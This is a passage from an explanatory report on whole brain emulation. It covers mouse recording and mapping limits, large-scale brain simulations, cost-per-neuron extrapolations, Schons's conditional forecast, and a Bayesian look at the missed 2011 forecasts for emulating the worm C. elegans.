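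Zanichelli and colleagues put the practical depth limit for recording single cells at 1 to 1.5 millimeters. A cube with the volume of a mouse brain would be about 7.7 millimeters on each side, so even a window across its whole top would allow recording from no more than a fifth of it. Surgeons can replace the top of a mouse's skull with curved glass that stays clear for at least 11 weeks. The largest recordings capture about a million neurons, roughly 12 percent of the neocortex but 1.4 percent of the brain, at two images a second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times as many as these recordings do.

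Electrodes can reach the deep regions, but covering much of the brain with them takes many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, needed 547 probe insertions in 115 mice across 11 laboratories to sample 267 brain areas during one decision-making task. Letting a mouse move freely also limits recording, because a microscope light enough for it to carry on its head records only about a thousand neurons at once. Chemical signals are even harder to follow, since the mouse brain contains at least 500 kinds of peptide and researchers have sensors for only a few neuropeptides.

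Mouse modelers will therefore need a way to infer neurons' function from their structure. Work on larval zebrafish may supply a first version, but researchers will have to measure mammalian neurons separately. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording the electrical behavior of individual mouse neurons, then using expansion microscopy to locate the receptors at the same neurons' synapses. Such experiments could reveal the smallest set of molecules that a whole-brain scan has to label.

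### Simulations with millions or billions of neurons

The Allen Institute's 2020 model of the mouse visual cortex shows what modelers can build without a measured wiring diagram. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons in a column of cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones that prevent artificial effects at the edges. The team estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them layer by layer until the neurons' firing matched electrode recordings. A simulated thalamus converts any film into spikes, so the model can be given the same moving patterns that a real mouse is shown.

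According to Zanichelli and colleagues, independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the visual cortex is wired. But a 2023 study found that the pattern of electric currents across the model's layers did not match recordings. The researchers had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas to correct the pattern, so the model had produced realistic firing even though some of its connections were wrong.

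Larger simulations use even less measured wiring. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built it from databases of cell types and of the pathways between brain regions, which show how strongly one region projects to another but not which individual neurons connect.

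In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team estimated the connections from brain scans that divided the brain into cubes 3 millimeters on a side, each containing about 2 million neurons on average. Schons adds that the brain scanned was that of one of the researchers, and that the model's neurons have only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as real ones.

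The Fudan team tuned the model until its simulated brain-scan signals resembled real ones, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model also predicted how people rated emotional images, with a correlation of about 0.66. These are respectable results for a model of brain regions, but they provide almost no evidence about individual neurons. If all the connections of two neurons in the same cube were swapped, the model would fit the scans equally well. Researchers can't run the shuffling test from the fly studies, because the Fudan model has no exact wiring to shuffle.

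| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | 127,400 | Synapses mapped in one fly |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2020 | 231,000 | Estimates from many experiments |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million | Databases of cell types and regional pathways |
| Human cerebellum on the K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | Statistical rules based on anatomy |
| Human brain at Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | Brain scans of living people |

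Neuron count does not measure progress toward emulation. The 2021 cerebellum model had almost four-fifths as many neurons as a human brain, but the smallest model in the table is the only one with a measured connectome. That model has also correctly predicted what happens when researchers activate or silence particular cell types. The others lack a measured connectome, so they cannot count as minimal brain emulations, but they do show that supercomputers can handle networks of their size. Simulating a network the size of a mouse brain is no longer very demanding, since Schons estimates that about 20 graphics chips could run a simple model of the whole brain.

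### What a mouse emulation would show

A fly emulation could succeed because researchers had measured nearly every type of neuron in living flies. A mouse emulation would have to predict the behavior of tens of millions of neurons that nobody had recorded. Its success would show that a scan and rules learned from a sample of cells provide enough information to reproduce a mammal's brain. Human emulation depends on this, because researchers will be able to record an even smaller share of a human brain.

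Researchers could test a mouse emulation by sampling parts of the brain. Optogenetics can stimulate chosen neurons to a depth of about 1.3 millimeters, and electrodes can measure the response in deeper regions. If the model predicted responses in areas that weren't used to develop its rules, it would be hard to attribute its success to tuning. The cortex would be an especially useful region to test, because flies have no comparable structure and people rely on theirs for language and reasoning.

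A mouse could also provide a more demanding test of memory than a worm or fly. Researchers could train each of four mice to find food in a different arm of an eight-armed maze, then scan their brains and run the emulations in a virtual copy of the maze. All four emulations would choose the right arm first by luck only once in 4,096 attempts. The mice would have learned the maze as adults, so the scans would have to preserve a particular memory among many others.

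## What success in one animal says about the date for the next

An animal is a good leading indicator if success or failure in emulating it should greatly change the expected date of human emulation. An emulated mouse that remembered the maze it had learned would be one such success to assess. A good indicator shares the hard steps of human emulation and comes early enough for people to act on it. These two requirements conflict, because the animals that share the most hard steps with humans will probably be emulated last.

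### Learning from success and failure

A milestone is informative if it is much more likely when human emulation is coming soon than when it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives human emulation by 2060 a 20 percent chance. The table uses invented probabilities to show how Bayes' rule would change that forecast, depending on whether researchers emulate a given animal by 2045.

| Animal emulated by 2045 | Chance if human emulation comes by 2060 | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
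|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Worm, if it almost always has to come first | 95% | 75% | 24% | 5% |
| Worm, if researchers can easily skip it | 80% | 70% | 22% | 14% |

An emulated mouse would triple the forecast probability of human brain emulation, and the lack of one would halve it. An emulated worm would hardly raise it, because the worm would probably succeed whether or not human emulation followed. Failure with the worm would lower the probability a lot if human emulation almost always required a worm first, but only slightly if researchers could succeed without one. A forecaster therefore has to know which steps are common to emulating the different animals.

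### What carries over

Mapping methods carry over well from one animal to the next, because researchers slice, image and trace brains in much the same way whatever the species. Tracing software also improves with use because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, proofreaders' corrections become training data for the next version. PATHFINDER, for example, was trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize realistic shapes, and it rejects combinations of fragments that look implausible. Each finished map should therefore make the next one cheaper.

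Larger brains need more accurate tracing software because their neurons are longer. A program that makes one random mistake per 10 millimeters of axon on average would trace a 1-millimeter axon perfectly about 90 percent of the time and a 10-millimeter axon 37 percent of the time. For a 100-millimeter axon, which would fit inside a human brain, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Software that almost eliminated proofreading for a fly brain could therefore leave a great deal of it for a human brain.

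Microscopes developed for one animal can be used on the next too. Schons notes that mouse neurons take less precision to image than fly neurons, which are much finer. From mouse to human, the main problem is the amount of tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that imaging a human brain with today's fastest electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years, 2,400 times as many as a mouse brain. Preparing the tissue might also be a problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, larger brains are harder to cut into smooth slices, and nobody has tried expansion microscopy at anything close to human scale.

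The basic equations for a neuron are the easiest part to reuse from one animal to the next. Hodgkin and Huxley derived theirs from the giant axon of a squid, and modelers still use equations of the same form for mammals. The numbers in the equations are harder to reuse because they differ between species and between types of neuron.

A structure-to-function mapping would supply those numbers, and there is some evidence that mammals have the regularities such a mapping needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex.

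Researchers would still have to adjust a mouse mapping for people. Another study in the same survey found that neurons in macaque cortex receive between a fifth and half as many synaptic inputs as the corresponding mouse neurons. If a modeler gave a neuron a third as many inputs but left each at its mouse strength, the neuron would receive only a third of the drive. Researchers could measure some of the differences in brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients, because its neurons survive long enough for patch-clamp recordings.

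### What doesn't carry over

Whole-brain recording is the clearest example of a technique that may work in one animal and fail in another. According to Schons, there may be no genetic tools for making the second animal's neurons fluorescent, the animal may not tolerate being held still under a microscope, or its neurons may lie too deep for light to reach.

Depth is the hardest of these obstacles to overcome, but scaling up recording to larger brains would take a long time even without it. The number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years, although optical methods have recently sped this up. At the five-year doubling rate, going from today's million neurons to a whole mouse brain would take about 30 years, and reaching a whole human brain would take about 80. Zanichelli and colleagues consider complete single-neuron recordings of a human brain permanently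 out of reach. A zebrafish emulation that relied on a separate recording of every neuron would therefore be weak evidence about when a mouse emulation might follow.

Flies also have stereotyped wiring, which makes it easier to combine data from many animals. Mineault notes that this wiring drives the fly's behavior, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does is learned. A fly emulation could therefore succeed even if nobody knew how to fill in connections that depend on what an individual animal has learned.

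A fly emulation also might not solve the problem of learning. An adult fly lives for only weeks, and much of its behavior is reflexive, so a model with fixed synapses could reproduce a lot of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer. How synapses change over hours and days depends on gene activity, protein synthesis, hormones and sleep, and researchers have no way to watch those changes at high resolution throughout an intact brain.

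One option in the memo is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure how they change. A million measurements would cost about $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion and could be the largest item in the budget for human emulation. Nobody knows how many are necessary. If researchers emulated a fly that learned as real flies do, they would know how many measurements they had needed for one animal.

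### The price per neuron

Mapping costs give a more quantitative way to extrapolate from small brains to large ones. The table shows the inflation-adjusted prices per neuron of the worm and zebrafish maps, and several lower prices, multiplied by the number of neurons in a mouse and in a human.

| Price per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (worm, 1986) | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
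| $100 (recent zebrafish projects) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14 | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| 1.2 cents | about $800,000 | $1 billion |

For a mouse connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to be about $14 per neuron, a seventh of the zebrafish price. Schons rounds this to $10. At $14 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost more than a trillion dollars, so an affordable mouse connectome would not mean that an affordable human one was close.

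How long the wait would be depends on how fast the price is falling. If the price halves every *T* years, and the larger brain needs a price *R* times lower, the wait is

*T* × log₂ *R*

A mouse connectome could precede a human one by less than three years or by about 18, depending on how fast the price per neuron falls. In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues use budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. To meet both, the price per neuron would have to be about 12 times lower for the human connectome than for the mouse one. From 1986 to 2024, the price fell by a factor of 165, halving about every five years, and at that rate a 12-fold drop would take about 18 years. But they also project a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030. This would require the price to halve roughly every nine months, and the human threshold would then come less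 than three years after the mouse one.

The historical rate comes from very few projects. The worm's map cost about $5 million, and mapping a larval zebrafish at $100 per neuron costs $10 million to $14 million. Researchers have learned to trace several hundred times as many neurons for two or three times the money, but nobody has tested the trend on a project that costs billions.

Multiplying by the number of neurons also treats every neuron as equally expensive. Mineault estimates that proofreading the FlyWire map took 33 person-years, or roughly 25 minutes per neuron. Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At that price, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion. The true average is probably much lower, because such estimates usually refer to the neurons that are hardest to trace, and most of a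 mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where many are tiny. PATHFINDER should also help, but even if it made proofreading 80 times cheaper throughout the brain, $1,000 per neuron would fall only to $12.50, which is most of the $14 available.

Imaging costs per neuron also rise, because a mouse has about ten times as much brain tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish, and a human has about 20 times as much. Some other costs fall, because later projects can reuse the microscopes. Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars and later ones tens of millions, if software largely takes over proofreading.

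These figures cover only the wiring. They leave out recordings of activity, most molecular measurements, and the work of building and testing a model. A forecaster who treats the price of a connectome as the price of an emulation will expect the emulation too early, perhaps by many years.

### How the fly overtook the worm

Progress in emulation so far hasn't followed the order of neuron counts, which would put the worm first, then the zebrafish or fly, then the mouse. Fly models have a better record than worm models of predicting the effects of perturbations, although the worm's wiring diagram was published 38 years before the adult fly's.

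One reason is that the fly had better data for this kind of model, including predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. Some measurements are harder in the worm because it is so small and flexible. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes no current algorithm can follow. He therefore rejects the common argument that if nobody can emulate a worm, emulating larger brains must be hopeless.

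The fly also received more money and labor than the worm. Proofreading FlyWire, BANC and the male map took about 115 person-years. The male map alone took ten years, according to the Russian news report *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The worm would need far less. Zanichelli and colleagues list a complete worm project among those costing $10 million or more, and an insect emulation among those costing $100 million or more. The worm still has no large, dedicated project, so its slow progress partly reflects funders' choices.

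This weakens inferences from the worm to larger brains, including Kaufman's 2011 extrapolation to humans. In the table of invented probabilities, the worm is closer to the last row than to the one above it. A forecaster can learn little about the mouse from the worm's graded electrical signals, its constant bending or the lack of funding for worm emulation. But some of the worm's problems are more general. Fly modelers also lack measured synaptic strengths, and they make wrong predictions because they leave out neuropeptides. Those problems should count against an early emulation date for any animal.

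If a worm emulation came from a better way to track crawling worms, it should hardly change the expected date for a mouse emulation. If it came from a rule that predicts a neuron's behavior from its molecules, and the rule also worked in flies, that date should change a good deal.

### Schons's conditional forecast

Schons's forecast first requires a well-validated emulation of any brain with fewer than a million neurons, which he thinks will most likely be a zebrafish's. In early 2026, he wrote that such a model could arrive between 2029 and 2034. His dates for later steps assume that this one succeeds.

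| Emulation | Date | Approximate cost | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain with under a million neurons | 2029–2034 | $100 million | None stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | $1 billion | Easily ten times the cost and ten more years |
| Human | By the late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Easily ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and the uncertainty he gives allows only for later dates and higher costs. The human date could easily slip from the late 2040s to somewhere between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, so the late 2040s is not his central estimate. He also expects the first emulations to be generic models that combine data from many individuals, so even one completed on time might not preserve anyone's memories.

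An emulated zebrafish in 2030 wouldn't bring these dates forward, because they are already based on a success of that kind, but it would remove one way they could be wrong. If no small brain had been emulated by 2034, the mouse and human dates would both lose their basis.

The forecast is based on conversations with dozens of experts and guesses from technological trends, and its cost estimates are consistent only if prices keep falling. By simple extrapolation, Schons puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, which is more than he expects the entire emulation to cost. If the mouse emulation costs $1 billion in the mid-2030s and the human one costs $30 billion about 13 years later, the cost per neuron would have to fall about 40-fold, because the human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. It would have to halve every two and a half years, about twice as fast as the historical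 rate for mapping. This is a demanding assumption, but plausible if software takes over most of the proofreading.

Success in a small animal could also directly affect later dates by attracting funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that global funding for basic neuroscience has averaged roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. A $1 billion mouse emulation would take two years of that funding, and a $30 billion human emulation would take 60. Both would need new sources of money, which they expect validated emulations of small animals to help justify. A successful fly emulation could therefore bring forward a mouse emulation by persuading funders, even if few of its methods carried over. Forecasters therefore have reason to watch what funders commit after a success, as well as the success itself.

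### If AI compresses the sequence

Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast many of these steps can go, and some of the laboratory work takes years of practice to do well.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a case in which superintelligent AI removes every delay except the physical ones. Working out the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing it with real mice would take two to four months. The human scan would take another two to four months. The memo gives a total of about six months if almost everything works the first time, but describes more than a year as more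 realistic.

Emulating a mouse first would still be close to essential in this scenario, because scanning destroys the brain, and a team that discovered afterward that it had missed an important molecule could not scan the same person again. But an emulated mouse might come only a few months before an emulated human, so it would be a poor leading indicator even though it would share almost all the hard steps.

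*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Either development would come before the start of Schons's range for a small-animal emulation.

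The memo's schedule allows two to four months for the mouse, which is probably too short to test thoroughly whether an emulated mouse learns, forgets and forms habits as a real one does over its life. An error in the rules for synaptic change might not show up until much later. The memo acknowledges that long-term behavior is especially hard to validate, and that a cautious team might want to emulate monkeys before people. Emulating monkeys first would give more notice of human emulation, but the extra time it takes would also give a team in a hurry a reason to skip it.

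Work on the scanning equipment might be an earlier sign of human brain emulation than success in any animal. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't exist yet. A three-month scan would take about four times as many. The team would have to order the parts, build the microscopes and hire more than a thousand people to prepare the tissue. To keep to the memo's schedule, it would have to start much of that work before it knew whether the mouse emulation had succeeded.

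## Missed dates for the worm and how forecasters responded

It will be years before anyone can score a forecast about an emulated mouse, but several predicted dates for emulating the worm have already passed. Most come from one 2011 discussion on LessWrong, and some of the people involved later explained what they thought had gone wrong.

### The 2011 exchange

Kaufman hoped to find a working simulation of the worm, but his 2011 review found only three projects that had tried to build a complete one, and none had got very far. Research groups seemed to try for a while and then move on. He concluded that human emulation was "a very long way out, probably hundreds of years".

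When readers questioned that figure, Kaufman gave a rough calculation. The worm had taken 25 years so far, counting from the publication of its wiring diagram, and might take ten more. He guessed that it needed about 1 percent as much discovery and innovation as a human would, and that early successes might attract enough people to make progress ten times faster:

(25 + 10) × 100 ÷ 10 = 350 years

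In a blog version, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), he allowed only 15 years for past work, which reduced his estimate to 250 years. He acknowledged huge uncertainties but didn't think anyone would upload a person this century.

The answer depends heavily on the guess that the worm is 1 percent of the work. At 10 percent, the same calculation would give 35 years. The formula also adds ten years to the human date for every year the worm is late, even if nobody is working on worms.

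One reader replied to Kaufman by citing the Human Genome Project, which was slow for years and then sped up. The reader suggested that about 90 percent of the real work had gone into developing the right methods. A project that has done 1 percent of its work in 35 years will need almost 3,500 more years at a constant pace, but only seven if the completed share doubles every year from then on.

Kaufman answered that he already had methods in mind, and that about 99 percent of them would still have to be developed after a worm was simulated. He noted that worms are transparent and so thin that chemicals easily reach every cell. They also have few inputs and outputs, their wiring doesn't change as they go about their lives, and they don't learn much. He agreed that this wasn't strong evidence. These traits explain why some worm methods might fail in people, but not why simulating a worm would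 supply 1 percent of the methods rather than 10 or 30.

Another reader thought the hard part was understanding individual neurons, which is much the same problem whatever the size of the brain. In that case, the worm would be emulated only shortly before larger brains. A very simple fly model has succeeded with feeding, which counts somewhat against this view, but the view could still be right about harder behaviors.

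Kaufman also consulted Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning. Hayworth said that David Hall, who helped produce the worm's wiring data, had advised that nobody should spend time simulating the worm yet. Too little was known about its neurons, including whether many of the synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Hayworth thought a well-studied part of a mammal's brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate.

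Stephen Larson of OpenWorm disagreed. He pointed out that no one had a connectome of the retina at the time, and that calcium imaging was far easier in the worm. He also argued that building a simulation would show researchers which measurements were missing. Hayworth was right that the smallest nervous system need not be the easiest to model, although it was the fly that overtook the worm.

### Dalrymple's forecast

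David Dalrymple, who was then starting Nemaload, was much more optimistic. He agreed that the wiring diagram wasn't enough, and compared it to a circuit diagram with everything but the wires erased. But he thought optogenetics would soon supply the missing measurements. He expected to finish in two to three years and wrote that he would be "Extremely Suprised" (his spelling) if the problem were still open in 2020.

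Another reader wanted to register these predictions on PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts. Dalrymple gave a 76 percent chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 8, 2014, and a 99.8 percent chance by January 1, 2020.

Dalrymple put the chance of missing the first date at 24 percent and the chance of missing both at 0.2 percent. These estimates imply that if he missed the first date, he should still have been more than 99 percent confident of success by the second. But missing the first date would itself be a sign that the project was harder, or had less support, than he had thought.

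Readers immediately objected that 0.2 percent left hardly any room for a disaster that interrupted science, let alone for ordinary setbacks. Dalrymple put 0.04 percent on such a disruption and 0.16 percent on the worm being hard enough to take eight years. He readily accepted that his estimate was an example of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. He added, "Unfortunately, being aware of the planning fallacy does not make it go away."

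One reader suggested subtracting 10 to 15 percentage points from any prediction about technology. This would have lowered Dalrymple's forecast for 2020 to 85 to 90 percent, which is still far too high but gives the actual outcome at least 50 times as much probability as the original forecast did. Another reader, who had seen how optimistic new doctoral students tend to be, gave a 90 percent chance that there would be no worm emulation by 2015.

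Nobody precisely defined "complete" or "functional". Dalrymple said his test was whether he found the result satisfying, and he saw little reason to write formal criteria. The missing definitions didn't matter, because no model came close enough for anyone to argue about, and both predictions were marked wrong.

Kaufman, the best-known pessimist in the discussion, was also too optimistic about the worm. He wrote in his blog post that a simulation would probably exist in about ten years, or around 2021.

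### Updates in 2014 and 2021

Three years later, Kaufman wrote in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* that not much had changed in worm simulation. He had become more pessimistic about human emulation, but because computers seemed to be improving more slowly. In 2011 he had estimated that a detailed human emulation would need computers about a million times faster than the best of the day. That is 20 doublings, which would take 30 years if speed doubled every 18 months and 60 years if it doubled every three years. Computer speed was probably the wrong trend to watch, since experimental data is now the main barrier.

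In a comment from 2019 or later, a reader who had searched for newer work thought the field was "still stuck" on the two problems Kaufman had described. Researchers couldn't read connection strengths from a real worm, and they didn't understand how those strengths change when it learns.

In October 2021 another LessWrong user checked what had become of the 2011 projects. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* reported that Dalrymple had left his project in 2012, and quoted Larson telling CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be. The author found this discouraging and ended the post by repeating Kaufman's "probably hundreds of years".

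The post drew a large response, and its author added three updates. In the first, the author cited Kaufman's 2014 explanation and a remark by Dalrymple that he wouldn't have had to cancel when he did if he'd had $1 million in seed money. The author now concluded that the recording technology was undeveloped and the funding wasn't there. In the second, the author quoted someone who recalled Dalrymple saying at a 2020 workshop that the technology was possible in theory but nobody was interested in building it.

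In the third update, within a week of publication, the author directed readers to comments by Dalrymple and others, described the lack of study and funding as a main reason for the slow progress, and said that things were improving. The author's view had therefore moved far from "hundreds of years", but the original title and ending remained, as did a mistaken statement that nobody had recorded Dalrymple's forecasts on PredictionBook.

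In a later review of the post, the author admitted that the original research was incomplete and had missed Kaufman's 2014 update. The author said the post was meant as a request for information, not a forecast, so readers who took it as a verdict on brain emulation gave it more weight than intended.

Dalrymple wrote in the comments that he had been overconfident about how easy the project would be with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012, and even more overconfident that other people would carry on with it. He still thought researchers needed to combine imaging of the whole nervous system with stimulation of individual cells, and he couldn't find a publication that had done so.

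By then Dalrymple had changed fields. Replying under his online name, Davidad, to the account of his workshop talk, he wrote that he still wished more neuroscientists were trying to understand the worm's whole nervous system, but that he preferred work more directly related to AI safety. He also thought that human uploading would be irrelevant to making AI safe if researchers built artificial general intelligence by the middle of the century. His departure is therefore evidence about his priorities as well as about how hard the worm is to emulate.

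Kaufman's 2014 post about the worm is still cited. After Eon announced its fly "upload" in March 2026, a reply titled *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* appeared on LessWrong, and a commenter there linked to Kaufman's post.

### Difficulty or neglect

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) notes that critics of brain emulation still point to the lack of a digital worm. The usual reply is that hardly anyone has tried to build one.

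Dalrymple's figures support that reply. He recalled that between 2014 and 2017 an undergraduate intern in Boyden's laboratory had once or twice looked into the idea for a month, and he guessed that this made up 3 to 8 percent of the global effort. If so, the world would have spent between one and six person-years on the problem in four years, compared with about 115 person-years spent proofreading the three fly maps.

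Money was also short. Dalrymple put the cost of finishing Nemaload at about $1 million. He had received about $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, who then lost interest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that even $1 million was at least ten times too little.

He also explained why academics didn't take over. A young scientist's best bet, in his view, is a project that advances one narrow specialty, is very likely to produce a publishable finding or tool, and has a plausible connection to a major disease. Nemaload failed on all three counts:

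- It needed advances in at least six areas, including genetic engineering, optics, computer vision and automated experimental design.
- Its final result would mainly have shown that neural activity encodes learned behavior, which most neuroscientists already believe. Partial results would have been worth even less, because every part of the system had to work before anyone could upload a worm.
- The worm is not the animal of choice for studying any human neurological disorder, and many of the technical solutions would not carry over to an animal with a skull.

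Dalrymple thought the first of these had become less of a problem since about 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions*, a proposal by Körding, describes a similar gap between institutions. It argues that measuring the worm's neurons is too big a job for one academic laboratory, too complex for a loose collaboration and not profitable enough for a company.

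These explanations don't fully separate neglect from difficulty. The project needs advances in six areas at once, and that difficulty is one reason careful scientists avoided it. If emulating the worm had been as easy as Dalrymple thought in 2011, someone could have done it with a small grant and a few years' work, whatever the career incentives.

A commenter on the 2021 post compared emulating the worm to landing a rocket on its tail. Airliners first landed automatically in 1964, and the commenter thought similar guidance could have landed a rocket at around the same time, but SpaceX didn't do it until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory in 1970 had promised to land a rocket this way by 1980 and failed, it would have been wrong to conclude that such landings were centuries away.

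Another commenter pointed out that the DC-X, an experimental rocket, had landed this way in 1993 on a budget of about $117 million in 2021 dollars. That strengthens the case that funding matters, because a funded team succeeded 22 years before SpaceX. But the analogy relies on a technology now known to be possible, and other neglected projects might have failed at any budget. A forecast in 1970 that the landing was at least 20 years away would also have been right.

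A third commenter described the opposite picture, in which a traveler sees a destination in the distance, estimates the walking time, adds a safety margin, and then runs into the walls of a maze that wasn't visible from the start. Some paths are dead ends, and the traveler has to turn back. On this view, missed dates show that outsiders can't see most of the obstacles, and more funding mainly helps people reach the next wall sooner.

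Well-funded projects have also fallen short. Schons mentions the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent's brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade, had related goals. It produced useful tools and data but missed several of its original aims. This shows that money isn't enough when the target is far beyond the available data. It is weaker evidence about the worm, whose nervous system is much smaller and whose wiring is known.

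Skuhersky argues in Asterisk that the attempts came too early. The GCaMP6 family of calcium indicators, which made neurons much easier to film, appeared between 2013 and 2015. SCAPE, a microscope fast enough to follow activity through a whole worm's brain, dates from 2015. Dalrymple had already left by then. If Skuhersky is right, the worm is easier to emulate now than it was in 2012, and forecasters should pay more attention to the tools than to how many years have passed.

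Work since 2021 gives some support to both sides. Randi and colleagues carried out much of the experiment that Dalrymple had been unable to find, so the measurements were feasible once a group had the tools and the interest. But their results fitted the wiring diagram poorly. Lack of effort explains the missed dates of 2014 and 2020 very well, but the worm also proved more complicated than an optimist in 2011 would have expected.

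Optimism about tools should be discounted somewhat. In 2011 Dalrymple thought optogenetics had just brought the whole project within reach. In October 2025 Boyden and Körding wrote that mapping and control technologies were already operating at the scale of the worm's entire nervous system. The first reader to comment asked why this should succeed where OpenWorm had not. A reasonable answer is that the new proposals would collect the data OpenWorm lacked. But Boyden and Körding give no completion date, so nobody will be able to check their optimism against a deadline, as people did with Dalrymple's.

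### When lack of interest is evidence

For someone who only wants to know when a worm emulation will arrive, neglect doesn't excuse a missed date, because neglect affects when the work gets done. Suppose a funded team could emulate the worm in five years, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone funds one. On average, funding would take 20 years and the work another five, for a total of 25. A forecaster who considered only the technical problem would predict five years, which is too short by a factor of five.

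But a delay caused by neglect is weaker evidence about larger animals than one caused by difficulty. Medical funders care much more about mice than about worms, so mouse emulation might not be neglected as worm emulation was, although no one has funded a complete mouse connectome.

Delay caused by neglect can end much faster than delay caused by technical difficulty usually does. One wealthy donor could quickly end the neglect of the worm with a large grant, and a forecast based on decades of slow progress would then be badly out of date. A forecaster who blames neglect should therefore watch for such a grant and be ready to change the predicted date.

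### How much a miss should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on whether anyone really tried. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A forecaster starts with even odds that emulating the worm is "hard" or "tractable". If it is hard, a team will miss its date with probability 0.95. If it is tractable and the team has proper funding, it will miss with probability 0.30. After a miss, the probability that the problem is hard is

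(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

Now suppose the project had barely any funding. It would probably have missed its date even if the problem was tractable, so the 0.30 becomes 0.90 and the answer falls to 0.51, which means the forecaster has learned almost nothing from the miss.

| What the forecaster believes about the attempt | Chance of a miss if hard | Chance of a miss if tractable | Probability of "hard" after a miss |
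|---|---|---|---|
| Properly funded | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Equally likely to have been properly or barely funded | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Barely funded | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Dalrymple's project belongs near the bottom row because he had about a tenth of the money he needed and stopped within a year or so.

The lack of funding could itself be a sign of difficulty, if funders are good at spotting hard problems. Suppose they neglect 80 percent of hard problems and 60 percent of tractable ones. Learning that the worm was neglected would then raise the probability that it is hard to emulate from 0.50 to 0.57, and the missed date would raise it only slightly further, to 0.58. The total increase would be even smaller if funders turned the worm down because it has little relevance to medicine, which is unrelated to how hard it is to emulate.

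Dalrymple missed a date in 2014 and another in 2020, but the second miss added very little evidence. His project had ended in 2012, so once the first date had passed with nobody continuing the work, the second miss was almost certain. Treating the two as independent, properly funded attempts would count the same failure twice and raise the probability of "hard" to 0.91. Each further year without a digital worm likewise adds very little.

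An overconfident forecast makes a miss look more informative than it is. If Dalrymple had been right that a tractable worm problem had only a 0.2 percent chance of remaining unsolved in 2020, the miss would have made it about 99.8 percent likely that the problem was hard. It is more natural to conclude that his 0.2 percent was wrong. A missed date is evidence about the forecaster as well as the problem, and the more confident the forecast, the more we should attribute the miss to the forecaster's misjudgment.

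### What Metaculus forecasters expect

The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, has several questions about the worm and a few about larger brains. The table paraphrases them.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will someone upload the worm before 2030, to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists? | October 2024 | 112 | 30% |
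| Same question | October 2025 | 115 | 33% |
| When will a digital model reproduce the worm's full range of behavior with at least 90% accuracy? | October 2025 | 10 | 2063 |
| Same question | August 2026 | 14 | 2050 |
| If the proposed input-output project has funding by 2025, will a model before 2031 predict what every neuron does when one is stimulated? | Closed December 2023 | 16 | 25% |
| On the same condition, will a tool before 2031 stimulate neurons and record all of them at once? | Closed December 2023 | 15 | 80% |
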